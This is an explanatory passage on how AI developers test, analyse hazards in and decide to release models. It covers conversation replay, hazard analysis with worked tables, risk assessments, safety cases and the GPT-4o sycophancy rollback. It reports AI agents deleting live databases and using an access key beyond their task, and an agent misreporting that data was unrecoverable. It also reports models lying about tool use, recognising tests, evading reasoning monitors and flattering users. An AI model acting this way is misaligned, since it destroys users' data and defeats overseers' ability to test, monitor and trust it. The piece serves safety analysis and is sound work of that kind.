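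An estimate that is off by up to ten times still lets a developer distinguish a risk of one in 100 from one in a million. Most of the measurements, however, tracked the probability of one specific harmful sentence, and a model could give the same information in many other words. Sampling whole replies is closer to real use but takes much more computation, so Jones and colleagues did this only in a smaller experiment. Their predictions of when the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

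The researchers also tested the method on behaviour that no user had requested. They gave a model up to 100,000 different sets of instructions, such as those for a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or moving its own weights elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by five percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. However, a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do with real tools.

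The line is fitted to only ten scores, so an unlucky sample can tilt it. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase, but going from 10,000 test conversations to 100 million real ones is a ten-thousandfold increase. They also assumed that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source, which is false if attackers learn from each refusal. And testers have to name a behaviour before they can measure its probability, so the method can't forecast a failure that nobody has thought of.

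### Replaying real conversations

A developer with a chatbot already in use can take its test questions from real users. Williams and two colleagues at OpenAI described this approach in December 2025, and Williams later tested it with colleagues on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

To forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release, a team starts with a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, after removing identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new kinds. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the team grades the new model's real conversations in the same way and compares the results with the forecast.

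For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results. (It had improved the method after the release, so the forecasts were blind but not made entirely in advance.) These are six of them, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
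| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but it wrongly predicted that calculator hacking would become less common. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. This behavior became more common, and its actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

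OpenAI's headline comparison covers cases in which the rate of disallowed content changed by at least half between one model and the next. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these 13 changes, and the hard prompts predicted seven. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. Replay's advantage was much smaller over all 27 comparisons, where it was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 also worked well. Replay had a smaller error than this assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but was no better overall. Replay is useful because it warns of large changes, which are the most likely to affect a release.

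Most of the biggest errors came from differences between the simulated and the real environment, not from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the cause was a mismatch in how the two systems generated replies, which they have since fixed.

Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files and websites that may have changed, and letting an unreleased agent use the live versions could cause an accident. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools, using the original results, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and records of similar tool use. They then asked a judge model to tell a real run from a simulated one. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model lacked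 these materials and 49.5% of the time when it had them, which is almost the same as guessing. OpenAI has since simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

Replay can reveal failures that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught it before release. The result is encouraging, but it is retrospective and covers only one fairly common fault.

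Replaying old conversations with a new model is still unlikely to reveal a very rare failure. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million, but it would happen about ten times a day if the model had 100 million conversations daily. Old conversations also lack the requests that people will make only once a new model can handle them.

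Only the developer has the private conversations, so others can't easily check its forecasts. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, considered public data as a substitute. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to make public. By replaying these conversations, they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The estimated rates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. An outside researcher could use this method to spot a large problem, but not to verify a company's figures closely.

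### Models that recognise tests

A test is much less useful if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. In October 2025, *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. By March 2026, such awareness had already influenced the results of tests of model behaviour, according to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026).

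A hypothetical model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. It correctly classifies 99% of tests, but misclassifies 5% of real conversations as tests. Out of 10,000 test conversations, it classifies only 100 as real, so the developer can expect about one failure and has a 37% chance of seeing none. If the developer sees none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 30,000 failures in 100 million real conversations a day, but the model would actually fail 950,000 times. Running more tests of the same kind would not correct this underestimate, because the model would classify nearly all of those as tests too.

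The recognition rates in this example are realistic. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Across six groups of standard tests, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records as tests. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The tests were often recognisable from obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

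A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so Williams and colleagues also looked at the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote while it worked. In tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers do not want), the model mentioned being tested 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real conversations and 0.007% in replayed ones. On these measures, replay comes much closer to real use than written tests do.

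Test awareness has become a bigger problem with newer models. Apollo Research found signs of it in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to the trade outlet Forkast. OpenAI lists this awareness among the limits of its alignment results for the model. Six days after release, it added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. According to the same card, GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. Counting how often a model mentions a test may therefore miss some cases where it has noticed one.

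OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports a further increase in signs of test awareness from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the newer model was also better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, while its scores on most alignment tests were similar. Mowshowitz takes the similar scores as a sign that alignment got worse, since he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. Test scores alone cannot distinguish this from the possibility that the two models are equally well behaved and the newer one just comments on its surroundings more often.

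Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that takes a simulated computer network for a game may attack it more freely than it would attack a real one, so AISI's results could overstate the danger. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked real servers during a test.

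## How do engineers search for failures before release?

A test measures only behaviour that somebody thought to test. To find other possible failures, engineers in aviation, car making and the chemical industry also use hazard analysis, a structured method for listing the ways a system could cause harm. They work mostly on paper, from a description of the system, so they can begin before it is built. Red teamers, who look for failures by attacking a system, need a working one.

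Hazard analysis can also reveal mistakes in a program's requirements, the written statement of what it should do. Testers usually compare a program with its requirements, so a program that follows a bad requirement will pass. John Thomas (2018), a safety engineer at MIT, told the US nuclear regulator in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* that studies had traced most software-related accidents to flawed requirements. The studies he cited date from 1993 to 2004, but AI developers find it at least as hard to put what they want into words.

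*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives an example from driverless cars. One requirement is that the car must get into the correct lane for its next turn. An added safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another driver brake, speed up or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared. Without the safety requirement, a car could reach the correct lane every time and still cause crashes.

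AI companies try to imagine such harms in advance. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* looked at the safety frameworks of leading developers in 2025 and found that they described workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method.

### Scoring the ways each part can fail

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of a system's parts. For each part, engineers write down how it could fail and what would follow. They then give each failure three scores from 1 to 10: severity, occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and detection (how hard it would be to notice in time). Multiplying the scores gives a ranking:

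risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Suppose a company keeps backups of its customer records. A broken backup disk sets off an alarm, so it might score 6 × 4 × 2 = 48. A backup program that silently stops copying might score 6 × 3 × 9 = 162, mostly because nobody would notice. The company should deal with the silent failure first. If a new alarm cuts that failure's detection score to 2, its total falls to 36.

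The scores are only rankings, so multiplying them can mislead. A rare disaster that scores 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 ranks below a nuisance that scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Careful teams therefore review the most severe failures separately, whatever their combined score.

FMEA suits parts that wear out or break at random, because manufacturers can measure how often they fail. Khlaaf objects that software failures come from design faults instead. According to slides from AVIATE (2024), an aviation research centre at the University of Illinois, FMEA and related methods rest on the assumptions that losses come from broken parts and that the parts break independently and at random.

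An Airbus A320 crashed at Warsaw in 1993 although its software had not malfunctioned. Pilots use reverse thrust to slow an A320 on the runway, and the software blocks it in the air, where it would be disastrous. Thomas (2017), in *A new approach to software safety using STPA*, explains that the software detected a landing from at least 6.3 tons of weight on each main landing-gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. These signs came late in a crosswind on a wet runway, so the software blocked reverse thrust for nine seconds after touchdown, and the pilots could not override it. The plane ran off the end of the runway and caught fire, and two people died.

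An analyst who works through a list of parts, asking how each could break, has little reason to think of software that works perfectly in the wrong circumstances. A good analyst might still have added "no reverse thrust after landing" to an FMEA table.

### From losses to unsafe commands

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed in the early 2000s, treats safety as a problem of control. Anything that gives commands to something else is a controller, whether it is a person, a team, a program or an AI agent. *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, an article by two Google engineers for the computing association USENIX, lists four things every controller needs: a goal, a way to act, a model of whatever it controls, and a way to observe it. At Warsaw, the software had a sensible goal and a way to act, but poor observations made its model of the plane wrong for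 nine seconds.

For example, engineers could use STPA at a company that runs the appointment system for a chain of dental clinics. One of its programmers uses an AI coding agent to improve the booking software. The agent can run commands on the programmer's computer. It can also access the company's live database because it sometimes needs real bookings to trace a fault.

The analysts start with losses, meaning outcomes the people involved will not accept. In this case, the company could permanently lose appointments, or clinics might have to turn patients away because they cannot see the schedule.

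The analysts then list the hazards that could lead to those losses:

- The live database contains missing or wrong bookings.
- The company has no recent, intact copy of the bookings anywhere else.

Hazards often last much longer than the accidents they lead to, which gives people time to find them. A missing booking does no harm if somebody restores it before the patient arrives. Having no backup of the bookings database does no harm until something damages the database, so the company could go without one for years and never notice. Engineers turn each hazard into a constraint by stating its opposite. For example, the company must always have a recent, intact copy of the bookings somewhere else.

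Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. It can also be written as a table:

| Controller | Controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Database service | Issue access keys, set up backups | Logs, alerts |
| Programmer | Agent | Give tasks, approve steps, stop | The agent's messages |
| Agent | Database service | Read, change and delete data | Results, error messages |
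| Database service | Bookings and backups | Store, copy and erase | Storage status |

The table already shows a weakness, because the programmer learns what the agent has done only from the agent's own messages and has no other way to check them. Google's analysts often find this kind of weakness. Holthaus writes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that software developers usually plan commands carefully but spend much less time on feedback, if any. A typical control structure at Google has 10 to 15 boxes, but one with only four showed that a controller lacked the information it needed for its decisions.

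For each command, the analysts then consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

| | The agent deletes data | The programmer stops the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Command not given | The agent leaves invented test bookings in the live database | The programmer lets the agent go on deleting live bookings |
| Command given when it causes a hazard | The agent deletes live bookings that it takes for test data | The programmer interrupts a transfer and leaves half the bookings missing |
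| Wrong time or order | The agent deletes the old table before it has finished copying it | The programmer stops the agent after the deletion |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | A clean-up of old bookings runs on into current ones | The programmer lets the agent resume before anyone has checked the damage |

Most people would think of a mistaken deletion, but fewer would realise that stopping the agent can also do damage. The table makes the analysts consider that possibility too.

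### From causes to safety requirements

The last stage is to work out how each unsafe command could come about. The analysts write loss scenarios, which are short accounts of the possible causes. The USENIX article sorts them by where the trouble lies: in the controller, in its feedback, on the way to whatever it controls, or in the controlled thing itself. If the agent deletes live bookings, any of these could be the reason:

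- The agent knows that the bookings are live but deletes them anyway to get rid of an error.
- The test and live databases have the same name, so the agent cannot tell them apart.
- The agent sends the command to the test database, but an old setting redirects it to the live one.
- The agent deletes only test data, but the database service also erases live data stored in the same place.

An instruction never to delete live data might prevent some of these deletions. It would do nothing about a misdirected command, and an agent may ignore it. The company needs requirements that hold even when the agent is wrong:

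1. No access key that the agent can reach, including any key in a file on the programmer's computer, may allow it to change or delete live data.
2. The database service must hold every deletion of live data for 48 hours and immediately alert a named person who can cancel it.
3. The company must copy the live data every night to a place that neither these keys nor a deletion in the database service can affect, and staff must practise restoring it every month.

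Hazard analysis leads to better tests because a tester can check all three, for example by trying every key on the computer against a spare copy of the live database.

A 2021 accident at Google shows why engineers need to be alerted to pending automatic changes. Google limits how much computing capacity each of its internal services may use, and a program lowers the limit for services that consistently use less. According to the USENIX article, this program received a figure that was far too low for one important service and, as designed, scheduled a large cut to that service's limit. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that somebody could step in, but nobody received notice of the cut. It took effect after the delay and caused a significant outage.

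The requirements have drawbacks. If the agent cannot change live data, a person has to make those changes. If the company deletes hundreds of old records a day, the named person will get hundreds of alerts and soon stop reading them. The company might therefore schedule routine deletions separately and send alerts only for the rest.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, an AI agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. The customer, Jason Lemkin, had spent nine days using the agent to build an app for SaaStr, a community for software businesses. SaaStr reports that the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had announced a freeze on changes and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But Replit's system could not enforce a freeze, and it used the same database for development and the live app.

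The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that there was no way to go back, but the data was recoverable. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" (SFist, 2025) and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, and the published app uses another.

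The second deletion happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes how the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a problem with its login details during a routine task in a test environment. The agent searched for another access key and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this key to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The agent used it to erase the live data in nine seconds, with a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the database.

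On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS could find no backup less than three months old, because Railway kept the ordinary backups in the same storage volume as the data. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything.

Railway later recovered all of the deleted data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for the company, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

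Crane and Railway disagree about the key. Crane says every key gave full control, while Abdelwahab says Railway offered narrower ones but did not make the choice obvious. Both could be partly right, because the narrower keys Abdelwahab describes limit a user to one workspace or project, whereas Crane wanted keys limited to particular operations. A key for one project might still have let its user delete that project's data.

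The dental company's three requirements would have helped in both cases:

| Requirement | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No reachable key can change live data | Prevents the deletion | Prevents the deletion |
| 48-hour hold with an alert | Lemkin can cancel it | Crane can cancel it |
| Separate backup that staff have practised restoring | Lemkin knows that recovery is possible | PocketOS loses a day of bookings at most |

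Only the limit on keys stops the command altogether, but its exact wording matters. Replit's agent had to change data to do its job, so Replit could not have met the requirement without first splitting its single database into separate ones, as it later did. PocketOS had already given its agent a separate test environment, so it would have seemed to satisfy a weaker rule, such as "give the agent a key to the test database only", but the agent would still have found the other key.

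Both customers also had recoverable data without knowing it. Lemkin relied on the agent for information about backups, and Crane had to wait for Railway. Google's analysts keep finding this gap in feedback, and better deletion controls alone would not close it.

Afterwards, Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked when it saw empty query results, according to Fortune (2025), and the agent at PocketOS listed the rules it had broken. These accounts are weak evidence about the cause, since language models can make up explanations. The permissions and the missing delay are much better established.

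The requirements fit both accidents so well because they were written with hindsight. An analyst at PocketOS in March 2026 might have missed the danger. A careful reader of Railway's documentation could have learned that wiping a volume also deleted its backups. But Crane believed that the key could only manage web addresses, and an analyst who accepted this would have marked the key as harmless unless somebody had tested what it could do.

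### Google's pilot

A pilot study at Google is the main evidence that STPA can find faults in ordinary software as well as in aircraft. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* reports that they found defects, and that finding and fixing them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

If each engineer gave it half of their time, the pilot took about five months of one person's work, a small effort compared with four major outages at a company of Google's size. But the engineers made this judgement in hindsight, when the cause of an outage is easy to recognise in a long list of possible faults. John Thomas, who co-wrote the pilot study, also wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, so the study was not an independent test.

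Other favourable results have the same weakness. The blog Entropic Thoughts applied STPA to an outage at Amazon's cloud service, using only public information, and concluded that even an amateur could have found the problems in advance. But the analyst already knew that an outage had occurred and which part of the service to study.

Google's later work is more persuasive because the engineers were looking for accidents that had not yet happened. The USENIX article reports that they found hundreds of dangerous scenarios and repaired the faults before they caused an outage. Each analysis took some weeks. Nobody knows how many of these scenarios would have occurred. In a stricter trial, two teams would analyse the same new system, one with STPA and one without, and seal their lists of dangerous scenarios before release. A year later, researchers could count how many real incidents were on each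 list and how many of the listed scenarios had not occurred.

### Cost and expertise

The work grows with the number of commands. For a system with 20 commands, analysts consider 80 possibilities, four for each command. If 25 of these are unsafe, and each could have four kinds of cause, the analysts also have 100 possible causes to examine. At half an hour each, the 180 items would take one person 90 hours, or a little over two working weeks.

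A smaller analysis can also be useful. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes how three people analysed a training programme on generative AI, each working about an hour a week for four months, or some 50 hours in total. The presenters called the result accurate but "not exhaustive". Analysts who are short of time can focus on the worst losses and trace only the commands that could lead to them.

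An AI company would have to repeat some of the work whenever it changed its model or tools. But according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, much of an analysis can apply to several products, and the control structure shows which commands a change affects. If the dental company gave its agent access to email, for example, its analysts would add the new commands and leave most of the table unchanged.

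Expertise may be a bigger obstacle than time. Google's three-day STPA workshop for its staff filled within days, but only about half of those registered came. Holthaus adds that most attendees never tried the method on their own systems. Google has since moved to short recorded lessons with homework, in which people begin analysing their own system as they learn.

### What the analysts leave out

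STPA guides analysts on where to look for hazards, but they must rely on their own knowledge of the system to identify them. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, noted that early users applied the method in an ad hoc way, and proposed a more formal procedure. Even a strict procedure cannot correct a false belief about the system. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI assumed that agents without communication tools would work separately. An analyst who shared that belief would have drawn a control structure with no connection between the agents, and so would not have checked that connection for hazards.

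The best protection is to include people with different knowledge. A database administrator may know what an old key can do, and a receptionist at a dental clinic knows what happens on a morning without a schedule. They may disagree about how serious a hazard is, and for rare accidents in new systems there are few data to settle the disagreement. Critics take such disagreements as proof that the method is subjective, but a precise-looking FMEA score would come from the same people's opinions.

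Failures are harder to anticipate in systems with open-ended uses. The dental company knows what its agent is for, but the developer of a general chatbot cannot list everything that millions of people will do with it. Khlaaf argues that this makes it impractical to assess the risks of general models as a whole. She proposes borrowing a practice from developers of driverless cars, who define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is supposed to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Analysts can then look for hazards within those conditions and for ways the system could leave them.

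The developer of a general model can analyse what it controls in every use, including filters, updates and shutdown, and each organisation that deploys the model has to analyse its own use. Private users who connect an agent to their own files are unlikely to do any analysis, so the developer has to make the default settings safe for them.

### AI assistants as analysts

Filling in long tables of possible failures looks like a good job for a language model. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* expects STPA's small, well-defined steps to make it easier to hand over parts of the work. But an AI assistant could also make engineers overlook hazards that they would have found by themselves. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, describes four ways in which this could happen:

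- The AI's list determines what kinds of hazard the engineers think about.
- They spend their time checking the list instead of looking for what is missing.
- They doubt a hazard that they noticed and the AI did not.
- Managers see how fast the AI works and allow less time for the analysis.

Siddique argues that these four effects multiply. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 60% of the hazards in a system, an AI finds 50%, and each effect cuts the engineer's chance of finding a hazard the AI missed by 30%. That chance falls to 60% × 0.7^4, or about 14%. If the engineer starts from the AI's list, the two together find 50% + 50% × 14%, or about 57% of the hazards, slightly less than the engineer would have found alone.

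If they instead work separately and then combine their lists, only the time pressure reduces what the engineer finds, to 60% × 0.7 = 42% of the hazards. If they miss hazards independently of each other, together they find 1 − 0.58 × 0.5 = 71%.

These figures are invented, and no one has directly tested Siddique's theory, though there is some evidence for its parts. Siddique cites a study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 suggested for an STPA, and an experiment with 758 consultants in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks the AI was bad at. Siddique's own estimate that engineers spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking the AI's output is not based on measurements.

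The result also depends on how capable the AI is, although Siddique concludes that it depends entirely on how people use it. If the AI in the example found 90% of the hazards, an engineer who started from its list would end up with about 91%, compared with 60% from working alone. Separate lists would be only slightly better, at about 94%. Today's models are much stronger than ChatGPT-4, so the risk that using one leads to a worse analysis has probably shrunk.

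Separate lists also help engineers estimate how many hazards both sides missed. Suppose the engineer lists 30 hazards and the AI lists 25, with 15 on both lists. The AI found half of the engineer's hazards, so if it found half of all hazards, there are about 50. The combined list has 40, which leaves about ten to find. The number missed is probably higher, because people and AI models tend to find the same obvious hazards and miss the same obscure ones.

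## How do developers decide whether a system may be released?

After engineers have listed the hazards they can find, developers usually carry out a risk assessment to help decide whether the system is safe enough to release. They identify possible harms, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and judge whether they can accept the risk that remains. Khlaaf warns against confusing risk assessment with risk management, the continuous process by which an organisation handles all its risks.

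### A risk assessment, step by step

Suppose a chain of pharmacies wants to add a chatbot to its app. The chain must first define how the chatbot will be used, because the risk depends on who uses it and what they ask. It decides that the chatbot will answer adults' questions about over-the-counter painkillers and cold remedies, and expects a million conversations a year.

The second step is to list the harms the chatbot could cause, ideally with a hazard analysis. One of the worst is an overdose of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States), which can destroy the liver. Many cold remedies contain it, so someone who takes one with ordinary painkillers may get a double dose. The chatbot might wrongly tell a customer that two such products are safe together.

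Next, the chain estimates the likelihood and severity of each harm. It expects one conversation in 50 to be about combining such products. In tests, the chatbot wrongly approved the combination once in 200 questions. The chain's pharmacists guess that one in 20 customers who get the wrong answer will take enough to need hospital treatment:

1,000,000 × 1/50 × 1/200 × 1/20 = 5 hospital cases a year

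When figures are this rough, analysts often use broad bands instead. In Khlaaf's example of a language model that produces biased text, the severity is "critical" because the text could lead to injuries to several people. The likelihood is "occasional", which means between one in 1,000 and one in ten. The top of that band is 100 times the bottom, which reflects how uncertain the likelihood is.

The chain then compares its estimate with the limit its directors set before seeing any results, which was one hospital case in ten years. The chatbot would cause 50 times as many. If the directors had chosen the limit after the tests, with a launch date already booked, they would have been tempted to pick one that the chatbot met. But a fixed limit can be too strict. If the chatbot would prevent 20 overdoses a year among customers who now guess, keeping it off the market would do more harm than it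 prevented.

The chain decides to add two safeguards. A simple program looks up the ingredients and blocks any answer that approves a double dose, and a second AI model checks the answers as well. The program catches 95% of the wrong answers and the second model catches 90%. If they miss errors independently, the chatbot will cause

5 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.025 hospital cases a year,

or one in 40 years. This is the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. But misspelled product names might fool both safeguards. If the second model catches none of the errors that the program misses, the residual risk is 0.25 cases a year, two and a half times the limit.

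A safeguard can also stop working without anyone noticing. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in a classifier that filters dangerous content. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company then revised its rating of the risk that its models would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons. The new rating was still no higher than "low".

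Finally, a named person decides whether to release the system. The pharmacy chain gives this decision to its chief pharmacist, because the app's manager may earn a bonus for launching on time. The chief pharmacist also lists the changes that would require a new assessment, such as a new model or a wider range of medicines.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim that could turn out to be false. The pharmacy chain might claim that its chatbot, when adults ask it about non-prescription painkillers and cold remedies, will cause no more than one hospital case of overdose in ten years. The argument is that an overdose requires a wrong answer, two failed safeguards and a customer who acts on the advice, and that these rarely coincide. Each part of the argument needs its own evidence:

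| Part of the argument | Evidence | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot rarely approves a double dose | 100 errors in 20,000 test questions | Customers may word their questions differently |
| The ingredient program blocks most errors | It blocked 95 of the 100 | New products may be missing from its list |
| The second model blocks most of the rest | It caught 90 of the same 100 | It may have missed the five that mattered |
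| Few customers take a harmful dose | The pharmacists' estimate | Nobody has measured it |

Laying out the argument this way makes it easier to challenge. A reviewer can ask whether the second model caught the five errors that got past the program. If it missed all five, it added no protection despite its 90% success rate.

Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. But safety cases can become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although contractors had recently completed its safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for decades.

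A claim can also be true even when the argument for it is weak. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about AI that automates research. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low, based partly on a small survey of its staff. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests.

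### Thresholds and system cards

The leading AI companies assess their most powerful models mainly by capability. They test whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, and the result determines which safeguards it needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI needs safeguards during development.

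With a capability threshold, the company doesn't have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can do well. But the framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and reasonable people can disagree about whether a risk is sufficiently small. The pharmacy chain's limit of one case in ten years is more precise, so it can be used to show that a system has failed.

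At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release under terms agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its own initiative after one of its unreleased models got into outside systems, and it began preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

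Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework, replaced that promise in February 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the company publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and make recommendations for the whole industry. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises people had based important decisions on.

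Earlier versions of the policy left release decisions to Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the company's directors, the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. Such a review can expose a weak argument, but it does not stop a release. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust had not requested a review of the August report.

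Competition gives developers a reason to loosen any limit they set. In April 2025, OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). The reasoning is that one more model adds little to the existing danger. Suppose that ten companies each release a model with a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster. The tenth company can truthfully say that its model raises the total annual risk only from 8.6% to 9.6%. The other nine can say much the same, but together the ten have created a risk that none of them would have accepted alone.

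When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that covers the model's tests, known faults and safeguards. The card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, includes its results against prompt injection and a warning that the model may recognise when it is being tested. Outsiders learn much of what they know about a new model from its system card. But the card normally comes out with the model, too late for outsiders to influence the decision to release it, and readers often have to work out for themselves how the results support a claim of safety.

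### The GPT-4o update

Thresholds for catastrophic capabilities don't screen out models that are dangerously agreeable. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A week later, OpenAI published an account concluding that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

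The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, in which a small group gets the new version while others keep the old one. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery before, but no test in the release process measured it, so OpenAI had to weigh good test results against the testers' vague unease. It released the update and later described this as the wrong call.

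Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 to reduce the flattery. The next day it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It acknowledged that such behaviour could be a safety problem, for instance for people struggling with their mental health or considering something risky.

The A/B test could not have provided much reassurance because it measured whether people liked the replies, which is close to what the new reward had trained the model to achieve. A model that has learned to flatter will do well on such a test because it flatters. The testers' impressions were weaker statistical evidence, but the testers were assessing something other than whether people liked the replies.

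OpenAI then said that it would treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when the figures looked good. It also promised to test for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes and their known limitations.

Deciding how many testers must object before an update is blocked is harder. If 20 testers each have an independent 5% chance of disliking a good update, and any one of them can block it, 64% of good updates will be blocked. Requiring two objections reduces this to 26%, but a real problem that only one tester notices could then get through. A sensible compromise is to investigate after any objection and leave the decision to someone who has read the results.

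### Assessors inside the companies

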